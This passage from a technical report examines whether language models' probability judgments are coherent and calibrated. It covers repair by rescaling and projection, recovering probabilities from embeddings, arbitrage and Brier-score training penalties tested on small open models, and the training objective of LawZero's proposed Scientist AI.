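On the data set where Laya was least coherent, its calibration was at its best when judged by the finer labels and at its worst when judged by the broad categories. Jev's calibration on the broad categories was also worst where its answers disagreed most, on CLINC150, and its results also reverse when judged by the finer labels. Three data sets are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern makes sense. Two sets of answers can disagree because either one is wrong, so one set can look very well calibrated while the error is in the other.

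Kato's certificates give the most direct evidence about calibration. In all seven cases, the error he could prove from incoherence was at least about half of the error he estimated from the correct labels, though it did not have to be so large. Much of the miscalibration in these four predictors was therefore visible as incoherence. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that calibration and coherence are unrelated. However, the predictors all sorted texts into fixed categories, and models that write longer answers or forecast events might behave differently.

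## Whether training or a different way of asking produces coherence

If incoherent answers are often inaccurate too, a developer might hope to fix both problems by making a model's answers coherent. The easiest way is to correct the probabilities after the model gives them.

### Rescaling and projection

Rescaling divides the probabilities of exclusive, exhaustive options by their total, which turns 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.54 and 0.46. Projection moves the answers to the nearest coherent set, here 0.55 and 0.45, and works for any logical relation between the questions.

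Neither method uses outcomes, so a repaired set of probabilities can still be miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "the claim is supported" and 0.3 to its negation in each of 100 cases, and the claim is supported in 50 of them. Rescaling changes the answers to 0.75 and 0.25, which are coherent but each differ from the observed frequency of 0.5 by 0.25.

A repair also makes answers consistent only within the set of questions it covers. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to "supported" and 0.6 to "not supported", and in a second set gives 0.7 to "supported", 0.4 to "contradicted" and 0.3 to "neither". After rescaling, "supported" has 0.54 in the first set and 0.50 in the second. Software could adjust all the answers together to make them consistent, but the answer to the next question might conflict with them. Large sets are also hard to check, because 30 independent claims have more than a billion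 possible combinations of outcomes. In *Latent Coherence*, rescaling the probabilities of the hidden causes left most of the gap between direct and rebuilt answers in place.

The theorem about coherent rivals guarantees that projection reduces the total squared error, but other measures can get worse. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Daniel Dragonevskiy projected the answers of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. For example, if a model gave a true claim 0.6 in one wording and 0.2 in another, only the first answer would be on the right side of 0.5. Projection would change both to 0.4, which would lower the total squared error from 0.80 to 0.72 but put both answers on the wrong side.

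### Recovering probabilities from inside the model

A model might have coherent probabilities internally but write incoherent ones. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, looked for coherent probabilities inside Gemma 2 9B, an open model. They used questions about dice, such as how likely two rolls are to total more than 8, because the correct answers are known. For 1,728 questions and their complements, they recorded the model's embedding, which is the list of internal values at the question's last token.

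They then trained a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses each embedding into ten numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the embedding from them. Zhu and colleagues added a second task. When they flip the sign of the first number and leave the other nine unchanged, the decoder has to produce the embedding of the complementary question. The first number therefore has to capture what differs between an event and its complement. They treat it, after a fixed scaling, as the log-odds *z* of the event and convert it into a probability:

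$$p=\frac{e^{z}}{1+e^{z}}.$$

Changing *z* to −*z* changes *p* to 1 − *p*, as the complement rule requires. The training used neither the correct probabilities nor the ones the model writes. At test time, the encoder processes an event and its complement separately, so their probabilities sum to one only if it gives the two events opposite values of *z*.

The table shows the results for 480 new questions and their complements, about combinations of dice that were not in the training set.

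| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Written, then rescaled | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign-flip task | 0.346 | 0.114 |

The method removed most of the incoherence but did not improve accuracy. The difference in error between the written and recovered probabilities was not statistically significant. On the training questions, Llama 3.1 8B's average distance fell from 0.24 to 0.07, while its squared error rose from 0.097 to 0.113. The paper concludes that models have a hidden ability to make more accurate probability judgments, but these figures do not support that.

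These results suggest that some of the incoherence lies in the readout, since the same internal values can yield more coherent numbers without any change to the model. But the sign-flip task pushes the method towards coherence, and simple rescaling did as well without using the model's internal values. The recovered probabilities also had a correlation of 0.90 with the written ones, so they contain much the same information. The experiment shows that a more coherent readout is possible, but not that Gemma has a coherent set of probabilities that its written answers don't reflect. Changing *z* inside the model and checking whether the written probabilities change with it would give stronger evidence, but the researchers leave this for future work.

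Results from earlier layers of the network show that coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. At one of these layers, the sum of the recovered probabilities for an event and its complement differed from one by only 0.034 on average, but the recovered probabilities had a correlation of −0.76 with the correct ones, so likely events tended to get low numbers. The complement rule treats an event and its complement alike, so it cannot determine which end of the scale means "likely".

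Zhu and colleagues asked about an event and its complement in one prompt and let the model reason before answering. The two probabilities then almost always summed to exactly one, and the squared error fell to 0.07. Because they made both changes at once, either the shared prompt or the reasoning could explain the gain in accuracy.

### Rewarding coherence

The other approach is to change the model through training. Dragonevskiy proves that ordinary training on text can leave a model incoherent even if it predicts the text perfectly. Suppose half the writers in the training text always assert a claim and the other half always deny it. Those who assert it write formally 70% of the time, and those who deny it 30%. A perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in an informal one, so a bettor can buy a ticket on the claim at 0.3, sell it at 0.7 and keep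 the difference of 0.4.

The predictor is right about what the text will say, because an author's style is evidence of that, but a user's style is not evidence of whether the claim is true. A larger model or more text of the same kind would not remove the gap between the answers to two wordings, because log loss scores each answer separately. The proof concerns an idealized collection of text, so it does not show how much of the incoherence in real models comes from this.

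Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training objectives that score groups of answers together. One version maximizes

$$\mathcal L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E\bigl[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,y_1,\dots,y_n)\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal L$ is an ordinary training objective for a model with parameters θ, the *x*'s are related questions, the *y*'s are the model's answers, and φ measures how well the answers fit together. The weight λ determines how much consistency counts. Developers could instead make consistency a strict condition, or push the model towards the nearest distribution that satisfies it.

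Critics could object that this only moves the difficulty to specifying φ. Pres and colleagues reply that checking whether two answers agree is often easier than producing correct ones. They keep the ordinary objective because a model trained only for consistency could learn to give answers so cautious that they never conflict.

For probabilities, Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a training penalty. The penalty changes gradually as the answers change. It can be computed without knowing outcomes, so a developer can generate unlimited questions with known logical relations. Andrews suggests that a second model could search for questions that expose violations. Andrews and Sarkar add that an exact penalty may give a less noisy training signal than a learned reward model, a neural network that estimates how good an answer is.

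Training on outcomes can also improve coherence. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on forecasting questions reduced arbitrage violations, although the reward did not measure consistency.

### Why the reward needs a proper score

The arbitrage penalty for probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 is 0.15. It falls to zero at 0.55 and 0.45, but also at 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, and 0 and 1, and it does not push a model away from any of these pairs. A model can therefore avoid the penalty by giving dogmatic answers, like the earlier forecaster who was certain that every share price would rise by 150%.

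A proper score makes unfounded certainty costly. Suppose a claim is true in a share *a* of the cases that look the same to a model, which gives the claim *p* and its negation *q*. If training combines the Brier score with the arbitrage penalty, the expected loss is, apart from a constant,

$$(p-a)^2+\bigl(q-(1-a)\bigr)^2+\lambda\,\frac{|p+q-1|}{2}.$$

All three terms are zero only at *p* = *a* and *q* = 1 − *a*, so the optimum involves no trade-off between accuracy and coherence.

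The Brier score alone has the same minimum, so the penalty is useful mainly where outcomes are missing. If the developer has verdicts only for the positively worded claims, the second term drops out. The first term then pulls *p* towards *a*, and the penalty pulls *q* towards 1 − *p*. What the model learns from the labelled questions thus carries over to related unlabelled ones.

### Experiments with a bettor

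Dragonevskiy tested this combination on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Some runs trained the model only on yes/no factual questions, with a loss that rewarded the true answer. Others also penalized it for the guaranteed profit a bettor could make when its probabilities for a claim and the claim's negation were inconsistent, or when its probabilities for the same claim differed between a Russian yes/no question and an English true/false question.

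The training objective in the first experiment had no term comparing the probabilities used in the bets with the truth. The second experiment added a Brier score for claims whose truth was known. The table gives averages over runs. "Chain questions" require combining several comparisons, such as who is older than whom.

| Training | Negation profit | Profit between formats | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on chain questions |
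|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.099 | 55.3% | 72.0% |
| *First experiment, 4 runs each* | | | | |
| Facts only | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| Facts and bettor | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| *Second experiment, 10 runs each* | | | | |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Facts, bettor and Brier score | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

Training on facts alone greatly improved accuracy but did not make the model more coherent. On average, adding the bettor in the first experiment nearly eliminated the incoherence on negations but lowered accuracy, though results varied widely between runs. One run kept its accuracy, at 85.5% on facts and 97.5% on chain questions, while two fell to chance on the chain questions. Dragonevskiy found that when training failed, either every probability was near 0.5, or the probabilities were extreme and agreed with each other but had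 little to do with the truth.

With the Brier score added, most runs kept their accuracy, though two of the ten missed the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance. This second experiment also gave the bettor's profit less weight and kept the best version of the model from each run, judged on separate validation questions. The lower weight was probably not essential, because four runs with the Brier score and the original weight averaged 95.1% on chain questions. But choosing the best version may have contributed to the recovery, so the improvement can't be credited to the Brier score alone.

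Runs with the Brier score but no bettor had a negation profit of 0.118, compared with 0.282 from training on facts alone. Their profit between formats was 0.137, no better than before, so the improved agreement between formats was due to the bettor.

In these runs, a formula calculated the bettor's best stakes. Dragonevskiy then replaced the formula with a small trader network that had to learn which bets were profitable. The network divided its budget among four genuine bets and four decoys, which paired unrelated claims and could not guarantee a profit. Its only inputs were the prices and surface features such as shared words. It learned to place about 75% of its budget on the genuine bets, up from about 50%. The language model's negation profit again fell almost to zero and its accuracy on facts was 83.6%, but its accuracy on chain questions averaged only 73.5%.

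The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, where accuracy on facts was 82.2% with the bettor and Brier score and 77.6% without them. It was less stable on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, where accuracy on facts fell to 51.3% in one of four runs. Four more runs with adjusted weights avoided this drop.

The results show that training can make small models much more coherent without necessarily making them less accurate. They are weaker evidence about calibration because they include accuracy but not calibration error, and a model can assign probabilities on the correct side of 0.5 for most claims while being far too confident. The test questions also came from the same kinds of templates as the training questions, so the gains may not extend to questions that users write.

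### The Scientist AI's objective

LawZero's proposed Scientist AI would be trained towards a Bayesian posterior, the distribution obtained by using Bayes' rule to update a prior with the training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the system's predictions as averages over competing theories, weighted by each theory's probability, as in the law of total probability. Answers computed exactly in this way are coherent because they all come from one distribution.

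*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires a training objective that reaches its minimum only at this posterior. The training data would record "the author wrote that the drug works" as an observation and treat "the drug works" as a hidden statement whose probability the system has to infer. A component called the Explainer proposes hidden statements relevant to a question. The Predictor estimates how probable they are and how probable the answer is given each possibility, then averages. It can also answer directly, but Bengio and colleagues call these quick answers "potentially incoherent". The objective penalizes inconsistencies among the probabilities of the hidden statements, so a Predictor that reached the minimum would give the same answer directly as it would by averaging.

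Coherence alone is not enough to minimize this objective. A Predictor that was certain of one theory without good evidence would be coherent but far from the posterior, so it would have a higher loss. The data thus serve the same purpose as the Brier score in Dragonevskiy's experiments.

A perfectly trained Predictor could still be miscalibrated, because the posterior also depends on the prior. Suppose the prior gives a disease a probability of 1%, the true rate is 10%, and the data contain too little about the disease to correct this. A positive test result that is nine times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it should raise the probability to 50%, but the Predictor would give 8%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior or insufficient data can make the posterior wrong. Their accuracy guarantees apply only in the limit of growing data and computation, so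 a real network might not reach the posterior and could remain incoherent.

The case for the objective is so far theoretical. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components.

None of the seven models Potash tested had this training, so the results provide a baseline. The two best models were already close to coherent on average, so a test of the Scientist AI would be most informative on harder questions, such as the linked claims described in words.
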